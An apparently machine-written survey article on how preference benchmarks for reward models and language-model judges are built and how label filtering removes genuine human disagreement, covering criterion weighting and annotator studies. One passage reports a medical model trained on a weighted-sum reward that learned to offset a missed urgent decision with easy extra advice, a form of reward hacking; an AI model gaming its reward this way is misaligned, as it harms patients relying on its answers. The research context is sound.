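# Building preference benchmarks that contain real disagreement, and how the selection of examples biases them

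## What preference benchmarks measure and why they usually leave disagreement out

A large language model can answer a request in many ways, and its developers want to know which answers people prefer. Asking people about every answer costs too much, so developers use a second model to predict what people would pick. A preference benchmark is a fixed test of that second model. It is made up of preference pairs, each with one prompt (a question or an instruction) and two responses, one of which a person or a model has picked as better. The picked response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

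A preference model is any model that predicts the pick. Two kinds are common. A reward model is a language model trained further, on thousands or millions of labelled pairs, to output a score for a prompt and a response. The response with the higher score is the predicted winner. A language-model judge is an ordinary chat model, without this extra training, that is given the prompt and the candidate responses and told to choose the best one or rate each on a scale. Errors in a preference model can affect the people who use the finished chat model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In best-of-N sampling, it writes N answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the reward model scores long answers too high, both methods will tend to give users long answers.

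The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the preference model picks the recorded winner. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, pairs one chosen response with one rejected response for each prompt, so guessing scores 50 percent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts one right response among three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 percent. Both benchmarks count the recorded pick as the right answer and give no credit for predicting that the pick was close or who would have picked a different response.

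### Two populations behind one number

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. With $r_A = 1.4$ and $r_B = 1.0$, the gap is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.60. A gap of 2 gives 0.88.

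Suppose A is a two-line answer, B fills a page, and 60 of 100 people vote for A. All 100 people might find the two about equally good but lean slightly towards the short one, so that each would pick A six times in ten. Or 60 of them might always want the short answer and 40 always want the long one. One vote per person cannot distinguish these cases, but a second vote could, because a person repeats the first choice with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ in the first case and 1 in the second. Giving everyone the short answer does almost no harm in the first case, but in the second it leaves 40 people with a response they would reject every time.

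The Bradley-Terry formula represents both cases with the same score gap. Training picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, and with all 100 votes in the data, the best gap for this pair is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405, whichever population cast them. If the developer first replaces the votes with the majority's choice, the data record only that A won, not how close the vote was. The training loss on this pair then keeps falling as the gap grows, and the pair's label no longer keeps the predicted probability that A wins at 0.60.

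### How a pair gets its label

Developers normally show each pair to a few annotators and record the majority's choice as the label, and they often drop pairs with low agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the majority vote as standard. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, from the chip maker NVIDIA, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The public release of HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs and leaves out those with high disagreement; Zhang and colleagues worked with all 12,000.

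Suppose a developer draws three annotators at random from a population that splits 60 to 40 on which of two responses is better. The panel's majority matches the population's majority 65 percent of the time, so a second panel of three would often produce the opposite label. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the benchmark retains 28 percent of these 60/40 pairs, compared with 86 percent of pairs on which the population splits 95 to 5. Of the 60/40 pairs it retains, 23 percent have the minority's choice as their unanimous label, because all three annotators happened to come from the smaller group.

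Zhang and colleagues found that 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2 have diverging preferences. They counted a pair as diverging when its annotators disagreed about the winner, unless every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. They attribute most of this disagreement to differences of taste and interpretation rather than annotator error.

Chatbot Arena collects labels from visitors to its website. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one, so the judge of each pair is the person who wanted the answer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built the human half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from these votes. They sampled 50,000 pairs so that the 20 chosen models appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and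 harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 pairs from 6,120 voters. They exclude ties when they compute accuracy.

Each of these pairs has a single vote, so nobody can filter them by agreement, and contested pairs stay in unmarked. Frick and colleagues rely on the dataset's size to keep any one voter's taste from dominating, which is reasonable for ranking reward models. But this doesn't identify which of the 16,038 votes another visitor would have cast differently, and each such vote lowers the highest score a model could reach without knowing anything about the voter.

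### What current filters remove

RewardBench 2 is a good example of removal because Malik and colleagues document it closely. They started with about 3,000 prompts and ended with 1,865, in six subsets, each with its own rules. About 70 percent of the benchmark's prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users.

For the factuality subset, OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled responses as accurate or inaccurate, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each group of four. The subset excludes the roughly 30 percent of items on which the two models disagreed. This is a sensible check for questions of fact, although it also removes hard items that one of the models got wrong.

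In the subset on precise instructions, each prompt carries an extra constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and the right response is the one that obeys it. Malik and colleagues noticed that this sets two criteria against each other, since a good answer may miss the constraint and a poor one may meet it, and they wrote that it is not clear in advance which matters more. To remove this conflict, they took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, which keeps general quality roughly level, and dropped constraints that badly damaged quality, such as requiring each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They also checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not otherwise made the chosen response worse.

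For safety, where a model has to decide whether to help with a risky request, the benchmark uses an adapted version of an existing classification of requests. It omits several categories, including subjective matters and underspecified queries, because people in the field still disagree about how a model should respond to them. In the Focus subset, the losing responses answer a subtly altered version of the prompt, so they are off topic by design and few readers would choose them.

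One small subset, Ties, does allow for several good answers. Its 102 items include a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer and keeps the scores of the correct ones close together. But nobody minds whether the answer is red or green, and Ties contains nothing like the disagreement between people who prefer the two-line answer and those who prefer the full page. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests language-model judges by having them pick the best of four responses, and it leaves out even this subset because Ties does not fit that format.

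Developers filter training data similarly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People verified a small part of the collection under a detailed protocol, and the team trained a "gold" reward model on those pairs. Models alone filtered the rest, which amounted to tens of millions of pairs. A pair was kept if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either a second reward model or a group of language-model judges. The developers also reversed the labels of the discarded pairs, making the rejected response the chosen one, and used reversed pairs to train one experimental model. They trained their main series only on the 26 million pairs they had kept.

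To check the filter, Liu and colleagues asked people to judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. People agreed with the label on 86 percent of the kept pairs and with the reversed label on 92 percent of the flipped ones. When two older reward models did the filtering together, the figures were 71 and 60 percent. The 92 percent figure suggests that most of the flipped pairs were labelling mistakes. If most had been matters of taste that split people evenly, people would have agreed with the reversed label little more than half the time.

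The filter and the human judges still disagree on a minority of pairs, and an agreement rate cannot show how many of those are matters of taste. It also doesn't show whether the filter treats both sides of a disagreement equally. A reward model counts as agreeing with a label if it gives the chosen response a probability above one half. If the models have learned the majority's taste, a pair that splits people 60/40 stays in the data when its recorded label came from the majority, but is removed or has its label flipped when the label came from the minority. The filter can therefore leave many contested pairs in the data while removing the minority's side of them.

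The human part of the pipeline also favors pairs that people agree on. Annotators took objective and uncontroversial pairs first and discarded those they could not decide. They also followed a written guideline for each pair rather than just recording their own preference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this structure "may not fully capture minority preferences".

### Whether contested pairs belong in a test

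The argument for removing contested pairs is that there should be a reason for marking a response wrong. On a 60/40 pair, the only reason is that two of three annotators happened to pick the other response. If a benchmark includes many such pairs, part of every score depends on who was on the panel. Malik and colleagues add that a benchmark made of human preferences sets somebody's preferences as the target, and that using objectively right and wrong answers avoids favouring any group. Their approach works for some purposes, since scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling across 113 reward models. But most of the tasks in that comparison, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, had answers that can be checked, so the result is weak evidence about requests on which people want different things.

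Another argument for leaving out disagreement is that it can harm training. In early experiments that they describe as under-studied, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn accidental features such as text format. Their experimental model that also learned from flipped pairs did better than the version trained without them on all seven benchmarks in their comparison, including the Chatbot Arena votes. The Chatbot Arena gain would be unsurprising even if every flipped pair were contested, because the majority's choice is the best guess about a voter the model knows nothing about.

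The first objection to removing examples that annotators disagree on is that the benchmark then leaves out ordinary uses of a chat model. Annotators split on requests for advice, for creative writing, or for an explanation at an unstated level. Without them, a high score shows that a preference model can recognise mistakes and failures to follow instructions, which is useful to know but narrower than predicting what people prefer.

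The second complaint is that majority taste becomes the standard without anyone having argued for it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the combined HelpSteer2 scores and measured the average gap between the scores it gave two responses. The gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 where they diverged, so the model separated the responses in divided pairs nearly as much as in settled ones. Training on every individual judgment instead of the combined label did not fix this, which means that keeping the votes is not enough if the model can only output one number per response. A benchmark that leaves out contested pairs for fairness, to avoid taking sides, cannot detect this problem in the reward models it tests.

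Whether a benchmark should leave out examples that annotators disagree about depends largely on how its score will be used. A developer who wants to catch factual errors needs a firm answer key and loses little by dropping these examples. But when a reward model will determine how long, technical or cautious the answers to millions of people should be, dropping them removes the judgments the developer is relying on it to make.

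Building a preference benchmark has four stages, which are collecting prompts, producing responses, obtaining labels and filtering the result. Disagreement can be lost at any stage, and later stages cannot restore it, so anyone who wants to recover it has to examine all four. For example, if both responses to a prompt are short, adding more annotators will not reveal who would have preferred a page-long answer.

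## When reasonable weightings of criteria pick different winners

Two people can agree on every fact about a pair of responses and still choose differently. They may both see that one response explains more and the other is quicker to read, but one person cares more about the explanation and the other about the time. To find pairs like this, a benchmark designer has to record how the responses compare on each criterion separately from how much each criterion counts.

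### The interval of possible scores

Suppose someone scores responses A and B on $d$ criteria. For criterion $k$, let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's, so that a positive number favours A and a negative number favours B. The list of these numbers, $x$, is the vector of criterion differences. A weighting $w$ gives each criterion a weight $w_k$ of zero or more, and the weights sum to one. The weighted score of the comparison is

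$$w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

and a person with weighting $w$ picks A when the score is positive and B when it is negative.

A dominates B when $x$ has at least one positive entry and no negative ones. A then wins under every weighting that gives each criterion positive weight. The criteria conflict when $x$ has both positive and negative entries, and then A always wins under some weightings and B under others. Many of these weightings are unreasonable. For example, putting 99 percent of the weight on brevity would rank a one-word reply above almost any useful answer. The designer therefore states which weightings are admissible and computes the lowest and highest values of $w \cdot x$ among them.

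The pair is contested when the lowest value is negative and the highest is positive, because two people with reasonable weightings then pick different responses. If both values have the same sign, every reasonable person picks the same response even though the criteria conflict. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the interval between these values to test whether a written set of criteria supports a winner. They also name no winner when the interval ends at zero, because some admissible weighting then gives a tie.

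For example, A and B might be scored on completeness and brevity, each on a five-point scale. A is two points more complete than B and one point less brief, so $x = (+2, -1)$. If $w$ is the weight on completeness, the weighted score is $2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$, and A wins when $w$ exceeds 1/3. The table assumes that people's weights are spread evenly over the admissible range.

| Admissible weight on completeness | Lowest and highest $w \cdot x$ | People who pick A | Chance that two people disagree |
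|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to +2 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to +1.1 | 92% | 15% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.2 to +0.8 | 100% | 0% |

In the top row, two thirds of people pick A, so two people drawn at random disagree with probability $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$. In the bottom row, nobody disagrees. The responses and their scores are the same in every row, so the amount of disagreement a benchmark appears to contain depends on which weightings its designer considers reasonable. Widening that range can add contested pairs but never remove one. A contested pair may also involve little disagreement, as in the middle row, where only one person in twelve would pick B.

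The choice of scale matters just as much. If the designer scores brevity in steps half the size, the same gap becomes two points and $x$ becomes $(+2, -2)$. A now wins only when completeness has more than half the weight, so people whose weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, who had all agreed before, now split evenly. A range such as 40 to 60 percent therefore has no meaning until the designer defines what one point on each criterion is worth.

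### Getting the range from people's choices

Few people could say what weight they put on brevity. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, addressed this problem in decision analysis, where an adviser helps someone rank options that differ on several criteria. In their method, known as robust ordinal regression, the person compares a few pairs of options, and the adviser keeps every scoring rule that reproduces those choices. An option is necessarily preferred to another if all the remaining rules rank it at least as high, and possibly preferred if at least one does.

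With two criteria, someone who picks B when $x = (+1, -1)$ must put less than 1/2 of the weight on the first criterion. If the same person picks A when $x = (+3, -1)$, that weight must be above 1/4. The pair with $x = (+2, -1)$ could still go either way, because its threshold of 1/3 lies between those limits. If the person also picks A when $x = (+3, -2)$, the lower limit rises to 2/5, so they must prefer A when $x = (+2, -1)$. Before the person has made any choices, necessary preference is the same as dominance, which Greco and colleagues regard as a poor guide because in practice most options are each better on some criterion.

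Their method is designed for one decision maker, so a benchmark about disagreement has to adapt it. If the designer pools the choices of two people who weigh the criteria differently, no weighting may satisfy all the combined constraints. It is better to work out a range of weightings for each person and admit every weighting that falls within at least one person's range.

### What language-model judges do with a conflict

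Developers often use language-model judges to label pairs, so it matters how a judge behaves when the criteria favor different responses. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test this. It contains 4,200 pairs of responses to 700 simple tasks, such as saying which of 66 and 11 is larger. Each response passes or fails each of five criteria: a correct result, two required supporting facts, the right format, a word limit and a required word. Software checks all five, so the correct vector $x$ is known for every pair. One response dominates in 2,566 pairs, the responses are equal on every criterion in 289, and the remaining 1,345 have a criterion conflict.

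In the main test, the judges saw only a list showing whether A led, B led or neither did on each of five criteria, not the responses themselves. The instructions told them to name the dominant response if there was one, answer "equal" if neither response led on any criterion, and answer "underdetermined" if each led on at least one. The prompt explicitly ruled out weights, priorities and majority voting.

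Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, handled every dominance and equality case correctly. They still named a winner in 9 percent (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81 percent (GLM-4-9B) of the conflicts. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B to see which of these verdicts depended on position. Across the six models, 577 verdicts stayed with the same response after the swap, and all of them favoured the response that led on more criteria, as equal weights would produce. Many of the other verdicts followed the position instead. On 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose whichever response was labelled A, both before and after the swap.

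Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the judge had exact criterion scores. Three models with reasoning on judged every possible five-entry list, in both orders and three notations, with three random seeds, and broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. Without the scores, a judge has to notice the conflict by reading the responses. On 400 presentations of conflicting pairs as text, with the rule stated, Qwen3-8B wrongly named a winner 84 times, Qwen3.8-27B 31 times, and the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol never.

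GPT-6.1-sol behaved differently when Pan and colleagues stopped telling it how to handle trade-offs. It named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations (44 percent), although it could still answer "underdetermined" and its own criterion scores showed a conflict in every presentation. In 119 of those 176, it gave no reason for letting one criterion outweigh another. It picked a winner more often as one response's lead in the count of criteria grew, from 5 percent of the time at one against one to 66 percent at two against one and 96 percent at four against one. When one response led on more criteria and the model picked a winner, it always picked that response. The output format changed along with the instruction, so removing the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

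A user who wants an answer has to weigh the criteria somehow, so it is reasonable for a judge to name a winner, but a benchmark label that records only the winner hides the weighting behind it. When Pan and colleagues asked the six open-weight models which response was better, with a tie allowed, the models picked a winner on 97 to 100 percent of 849 conflicts. A developer who collects labels this way gets a dataset with hardly any visible disagreement, and several judges may agree on a label only because they all count the criteria that favour each response. Some newer tests of judges check for this problem. *Multi-Crit* (2025), for example, measures whether a judge of prompts with images notices that two criteria favour different responses.

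TradeoffBench can't show how common conflicts are among real requests, because its designers generated the answers to create conflicts. Measuring how common they are requires people to judge their own conversations.

### How often a person's own criteria settle the choice

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) collected such judgments in a project named HUMAINE. Each of 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then chose model A, model B or a tie on each of four criteria (task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety) and, separately, overall.

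Pan and colleagues coded the marks as +1, 0 and −1 and analysed 30,425 of the comparisons. One model dominated the other in 78 percent of them. In those cases, participants who named an overall winner chose the dominated model less than 1 percent of the time.

To settle more comparisons, they limited every weight to between 0.20 and 0.40. The four weights sum to one, so the floor of 0.20 already implies the ceiling. These limits settle every comparison in which a model leads on three criteria and trails on one. Even if the criterion on which it trails gets the full 0.40, the other three total 0.60, so the model wins by at least 0.20. The limits don't settle comparisons in which a model leads on two criteria, trails on one and ties on the fourth, because the criterion on which it trails can have 0.40 while the two on which it leads have 0.20 each, which makes the score zero.

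The next table shows how the result depends on the floor. The error rate is the share of participants, among those who named an overall winner, who chose the opposite of the winner the criteria gave. The rate for two against one comes from subtracting counts that Pan and colleagues report for a rule with equal weights.

| Pattern of criterion marks | Comparisons | Settled when every weight is | Error |
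|---|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 23,732 | above 0 | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 756 | above 1/6 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, one tie | 2,222 | above 1/5 | 13.1% |
| Evenly split or all tied | 3,715 | never | – |

The limits of 0.20 to 0.40 add only 756 comparisons, which raises the settled share from 78.0 to 80.5 percent. The error rate on these additions is more than four times the rate under dominance, but they are so few that the overall rate rises only from 0.87 to 0.97 percent. The overall rate can therefore stay low even when the premise behind the additions is weak. Raising the floor from 0.20 to 0.21 would settle another 2,222 comparisons, and lowering it to 0.19 would make those same comparisons contested. Nobody could defend 0.21 over 0.19 as the limit of what is reasonable. A designer who reports one number for contested pairs should at least report how it changes with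 the limits.

The errors also roughly indicate how strongly a conflict divides people. If all comparisons where the criteria split two against one were alike, 13 percent of people would go against the majority of their own criteria. Two people with the same marks would then disagree about 23 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if people were evenly split.

Pan and colleagues also tried an uneven set of limits that let trust and safety take up to 0.55 of the weight, kept the other ceilings at 0.40 and lowered the floor to 0.10. These limits no longer determine a winner in the 238 comparisons where trust and safety stood alone against the other three criteria. Their figures imply an error rate of about 6 percent on those comparisons under the original limits, against about 3 percent when some other criterion stood alone. Each group had only 14 errors, but the gap is what one would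 expect if some participants put trust and safety well above everything else.

Ties may have raised the 78 percent figure, because a lead on one criterion is enough for dominance if the rest are level. Petrova and colleagues report ties in 65 percent of judgments on trust and safety but only 10 percent of overall judgments. Participants who liked one model may also have rated it higher on every criterion. And because each comparison has one judge, the figure describes how often a person's own criteria agree, not how often different people agree. Agreement between people is much less certain. In the MultiPref data, Pan and colleagues found that replacing an annotator's own criterion scores with the average of the other annotators' scores raised the error under dominance from 0.6 to 28.8 percent.

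### Preferences that weights cannot describe

A weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for any loss on another, and that the value of a gain does not depend on the rest of the response. Greco and colleagues call the second assumption, independence, "rather strong". Three familiar kinds of preference are hard to reconcile with it.

A veto is a refusal to accept a response that falls below some minimum, whatever its other merits. Suppose a reader scores medical answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and clarity, and will not accept an accuracy of 1. In one pair, A scores 5 for accuracy and B scores 4, but B scores three points higher for clarity, so the reader picks B. In another pair, A scores 2 for accuracy and B scores 1, and B again scores three points higher for clarity, but the reader picks A. Both pairs have the same score differences, $x = (+1, -3)$, so no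 weighting can reproduce both choices. The differences don't show how high or low each response scored. The scoring rules in robust ordinal regression are more flexible because they can make the step from 1 to 2 worth far more than the step from 4 to 5.

Training experiments suggest that ignoring this is harmful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria as its reward. The model's score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to check whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It had learned to make up for a missed or buried decision, such as an urgent referral, with easy extra advice. Regrouping the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it recovered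 about a third of the loss. A language model did all the scoring, and the experiment concerns training rather than people's choices, so it shows only that a weighted sum permits this kind of compensation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead uses an explicit veto, which reduces the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. A benchmark designer can do something similar by applying the minimum standards first and using weights only for pairs in which both responses pass.

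Weights can represent most strict priorities. On five-point scales, someone who always puts accuracy before brevity, and uses brevity only to break ties, behaves exactly like someone who puts more than 0.8 of the weight on accuracy, because one point of accuracy then outweighs the largest possible brevity gap of four points. But the range of weights that the designer admits can exclude such people. On HUMAINE's three-way marks, a criterion needs more than half the weight to overrule the other three combined. A designer who caps each weight at 0.40 therefore treats anyone who always puts safety first as unreasonable, while a cap of 0.55 would include them.

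Interactions between criteria are harder to repair. Worked steps add value to a correct solution but almost none to a wrong one. If solution A shows its steps and solution B is shorter, a student may pick A when both are correct and B when both are wrong. The vector $x$ is the same in both cases, because the solutions don't differ in correctness, A leads on steps and B leads on brevity. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) gives the example of a dean who ranks students by their grades in mathematics and physics. Among strong students, good grades in both subjects count for more than their sum, and among weaker students the two grades partly duplicate each other.

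Decision analysts handle this with the Choquet integral, which assigns a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each one alone. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) combines it with people's choices between pairs, but calls the difficulty of finding the weights one of the integral's greatest drawbacks. With four criteria, it has 14 free numbers, compared with 3 for a weighted average. In work on language models, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead draws a graph of which criteria depend on which, so that a response earns less for a step whose premise has failed.

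It is still unclear how badly real preferences break the additive model. When Pan and colleagues fitted weights to the choices of 80 MultiPref annotators, they found a weighting that suited each of 78 annotators, but they had only about two choices per person, and some weighting will fit almost any two choices. When language-model judges were simply asked to pick the better response, even the best single weighting left 13 to 32 percent of a judge's verdicts on conflicts unexplained, partly because the order of presentation swayed the judges. A designer can run a sharper test by showing one person several pairs that have the same $x$ at different levels of quality. If the person chooses differently across these pairs and makes the same choices on repetition, something other than the weights is affecting them, and people may disagree about pairs that the interval marks as uncontested.

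## Telling genuine disagreement from error and noise

Annotators can split on a pair even if they all weigh the criteria the same way. One may have missed a mistake, interpreted the prompt differently or clicked without reading. The votes look the same in every case, so a designer needs other evidence to find out why they split.

| Cause of the split | Example | Keep the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Different weightings | Both annotators see that A is more complete and B is shorter, but only one puts length first | Yes |
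| Different readings of the prompt | "Tell me about Java" means an island to one annotator and a programming language to another | Disputed |
| Different assessments on one criterion | One annotator finds a joke funny and another doesn't, or one spots a false date that another misses | Yes for taste, no for fact |
| Near-identical responses | B is a rewording of A | No |
| Carelessness | An annotator reads only the first line | No |
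| Choices made up on the spot | An annotator has no view on two greetings but has to pick one | Disputed |

When annotators split over what a prompt means, it is disputed whether they genuinely disagree, because they usually judge prompts that somebody else wrote. The person who asked about Java knew which one they meant, and two annotators who also knew would probably agree. But a chat model has to answer the same unclear prompt, so leaving these pairs out would hide a real difficulty. A designer who keeps them should label them, since a preference model can do well on them just by guessing the more common meaning.

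Researchers also differ on what to assume when the cause of a disagreement is unknown. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, interpretation and differing values as sources of disagreement, and rejects the view that disagreement is merely measurement error. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), by contrast, gives choices by annotators from cultural minorities less weight in training the further they depart from a general reward model's scores, on the grounds that large departures are more likely to be mistakes. As with the filter for Skywork-Reward-V2, if the general model has mostly learned majority taste, this method would treat genuine minority preferences as mistakes.

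### Ten causes in two datasets

The most detailed evidence on the causes of disagreement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who examined pairs that annotators disagreed on in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chat models. MultiPref's 189 annotators judged about 225 pairs each, and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators judged about 75 each. Agreement was low in both datasets. Weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

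In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. The dataset's creators assumed that annotators within each group would not vary. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1 percent of the 10,461 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues drew up their list of causes from 100 randomly chosen split pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

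| Class | Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Which valid reading to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
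| Refusals | Safety | Refusing because a request is risky | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Refusing because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | Whether a mistake is there and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so both are promising sources of pairs that set brevity against completeness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or interpretation influenced more than 75 percent of the disagreements.

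This conclusion is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, which don't show whether an annotator was paying attention. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, and no class covers careless annotators. The researchers also labelled only split pairs. Responses to the same prompt often differ in length, and without labels for unanimous pairs we can't tell whether length differences are more common where annotators disagree.

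### How preference models treat split pairs

Zhang and colleagues built their reward models on Llama 3 8B, a small model released in 2024. As on HelpSteer2, their Bradley-Terry model for MultiPref barely distinguished split pairs from settled ones. It gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.80 on split pairs and 0.79 on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice.

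They also measured how often a model ranked a strongly split pair as more contested than one without such a split. Guessing would score 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Reward models that predicted a spread of scores for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but they would still misclassify many pairs.

A language-model judge had the same weakness. It named a winner on 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs that split annotators and 73 percent of the undisputed pairs, but only 43 percent of the pairs that most annotators had called ties. It could therefore identify many pairs on which annotators had no preference, but not pairs on which their preferences conflicted. When annotators split over a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal 18 percent.

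Zhang and colleagues then used one of their reward models to find the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, that were most likely to divide people. Twenty-one of the top 50 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge favoured compliance in all of them. The researchers recommend removing such examples from general benchmarks. A designer who wants a benchmark to contain disagreement could use the same method to find examples to include.

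Those models are now old, but newer judges also tend to agree with one side when annotators disagree. Jha tested three open-weight judges, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 models, on MultiPref pairs where the experts' majority label differed from the crowdworkers'. The judges matched one of the two labels on 73 to 80 percent of these pairs, and all three matched the crowdworkers' label more often than the experts'.

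*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students compare 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without reasoning training. Stories from reasoning models received 55 percent of the students' votes, but a panel of language-model judges preferred them in 98 percent of pairs. These figures are not directly comparable, because a judge that always matched a four-to-three majority could also reach 98 percent. The disagreement is clearer in the 20 pairs that compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, where the students gave R1 only 43 percent of their votes but the judges chose it in 95 percent of pairs.

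### Scoring the criteria and weighting them

If people prefer different responses mainly because they weigh criteria differently, they should largely agree on how the responses compare on each criterion. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, whose annotators marked which response was better overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When one response dominated the other on the criterion marks, they predicted that the annotator would choose it overall. They made one prediction from the annotator's own marks and another from the average marks of the other three annotators on the same pair.

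The comparison covers 2,707 overall choices by 80 annotators. Predictions from an annotator's own marks were wrong 16 times (0.6 percent), while predictions from the average of the others' marks were wrong 780 times (28.8 percent). Averaging does not explain the gap, because using a single other annotator's marks produced a similar gap of 29 percentage points on 2,175 choices. No annotator's choices were easier to predict from other people's marks than from their own.

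Different weightings cannot explain these errors. In all 2,707 cases, both sets of marks showed dominance, so each set gave the same winner under any weighting that counts every criterion. If the two winners differ, the annotators must have marked the criteria differently. A benchmark that varies only the weights on one person's marks would miss all 780 of these mismatches.

The study does not show what share of all disagreement comes from the marks, because the comparison leaves out 808 of the 3,515 judgments in which the annotators named an overall winner. The omitted judgments include every one in which either set of marks contained a conflict, and weights matter only when there is such a conflict.

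The marks may also hide some differences in weighting. MultiPref has no separate criterion for brevity, so someone who likes short answers can mark the short one as more helpful, while someone who likes detail marks the long one. They weigh brevity against completeness differently, but the data record different assessments of helpfulness. Annotators may also pick a winner first and then mark the criteria to match, which would help explain an error rate as low as 0.6 percent. A designer can reduce both problems by using narrower criteria and having one group mark the criteria while another chooses the overall winner.

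Pan and colleagues found 73 MultiPref pairs on which all four annotators agreed, for every criterion, which response was better or that the two were tied. In 23 of these pairs, the criteria conflicted. If annotators choose different overall winners on such a pair, they either weigh the criteria differently or disagree about how much better one response is on a criterion. These pairs are therefore the cleanest candidates for a benchmark about weighting, but 23 are far too few to build one.

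A strong judge model cannot simply supply the missing marks. Pan and colleagues gave the 23 pairs to GPT-6.1-sol in both orders, with instructions to name a winner only if one response dominated. It named one in 16 of 45 valid presentations. In all 16, its own marks showed one response dominating, so it had followed the rule but marked the responses differently from all four people. Three open-weight judges named winners in 54 to 86 percent of their valid presentations.

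### Ties, near-copies and careless answers

Much apparent disagreement is between someone who has a preference and someone who doesn't. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas from AI systems, human annotators gave the same answer only 44 percent of the time but chose opposite winners only 10 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent of cases, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. A tie shows that one annotator was indifferent, which is weaker evidence of conflicting tastes than two opposite choices.

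How researchers count ties can change which pairs look contested. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response and discards pairs whose two responses have equal totals. This removes pairs that every annotator called a tie, but also pairs where two annotators preferred one response and two preferred the other.

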